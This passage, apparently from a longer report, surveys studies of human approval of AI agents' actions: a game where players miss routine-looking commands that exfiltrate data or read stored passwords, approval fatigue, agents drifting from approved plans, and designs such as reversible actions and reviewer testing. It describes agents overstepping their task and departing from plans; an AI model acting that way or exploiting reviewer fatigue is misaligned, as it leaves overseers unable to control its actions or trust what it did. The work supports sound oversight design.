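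The game's author warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a programmer would meet at work, and players knew to look for them. The game can't show whether people would miss more threats at work because they have stopped expecting them, or fewer because they have more time.

Comparing commands within the game is more useful. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that overstepped the task, for example by reading stored passwords and keys. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, at 65% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has saved as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside address. The script's contents were visible just above the prompt, but the command looked routine.

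Players also refused harmless commands, blocking `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time even though it only deletes files that the software can rebuild. The same command with a different path can erase a whole disk, so players may have reacted to how it looked. A preview might have prevented both mistakes by showing data leaving the computer in the earlier case and the deletion of a few replaceable files in this one.

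The game offers only weak evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the prompts continue. Players missed more threats towards the end of a run, but by then they were also running out of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that in practice, users who face frequent prompts often approve everything blindly or switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without asking.

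scalex.dev also reports an internal Anthropic study from August 2026 with 1,053 testers. People asked about everything missed 86.4% of threats, compared with 11% for Anthropic's automatic reviewer. That is a very large difference, but the account doesn't give the share of harmless actions that each of them blocked. A reviewer can miss nothing by refusing everything. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

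### When the plan changes after approval

Even when a reviewer studies a plan carefully before approving it, the agent may do something different. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many put considerable work into a plan with the agent and later treated it as an accurate account of what the agent had done. They rarely watched the agent work, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." To check the result, they often relied on tests and quick skimming.

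Another developer found that an agent could make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. If that happens, the finished code may not follow the plan the developer approved. The interviews don't show how often agents depart from their plans, and agents have improved since 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which may have needed only light supervision. One developer who worked on a larger system read and approved every line.

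Sometimes an agent has to change its plan, for example because a website is down. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the user's role in re-planning as a separate design question. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to see more clearly what had changed since the previous plan. Otherwise, they would have to reread the whole plan or trust that the changes were minor.

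The files can also change while the plan stays the same. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that what an agent sees may be out of date, and that even a short delay between a check and an action can cause a failure. Suppose the user approves a list of 212 old reports at noon and the agent deletes them at six. If the agent repeats the search at six, it may delete files that were not on the approved list. If it uses the noon list, it may delete a report that a colleague updated at three. It is safer to delete only the files on the approved list that nobody has changed since the approval.

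### Asking less often

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse, as Magentic-UI does. Tang and colleagues' study gives this some support. Their participants accepted most of the agent's choices without much thought, but almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. The model that chose the prompts asked about all seven overreaching actions and only three of the necessary ones. Seven of every ten prompts were about actions participants should have questioned, but they still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The model selected actions that might exceed the request, not irreversible ones, and a day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. But permanence alone didn't seem to make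 people more careful. When asked about every action, 12 of 34 participants approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, the same number that let the agent read their bank transactions. They might have been more cautious with real files.

Designers can avoid some prompts by making the action reversible. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel the action or a button to undo it, but did not test either. For the Reports folder, the agent could move old files to a holding folder for 30 days. The user could then recover the lease even if she had overlooked it on the list. Reversing the action wouldn't help with a leaked password or an email that someone has already read.

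Firm rules can also replace prompts, if people are willing to write them. All the private-data actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary. Only ten of 35 participants chose one. The other 25 didn't know what the agent would propose, and their caution was reasonable, since "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 necessary actions.

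When an action needs approval, the user can decide what she expects it to do before she sees the preview, as some of the veterinary radiologists formed their own view before seeing the AI's answers. She could write down roughly how many files she expects the agent to delete and which ones she must keep. If she expects about 200, a list of 1,400 will be hard to overlook. None of these agent studies tested this, and it would take too long for every command, but it would be worth a minute before emptying a folder.

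An organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally showing them actions they should refuse, with the software set not to carry them out, and counting how many they approve. It would also have to count refusals of good actions, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get the best score.
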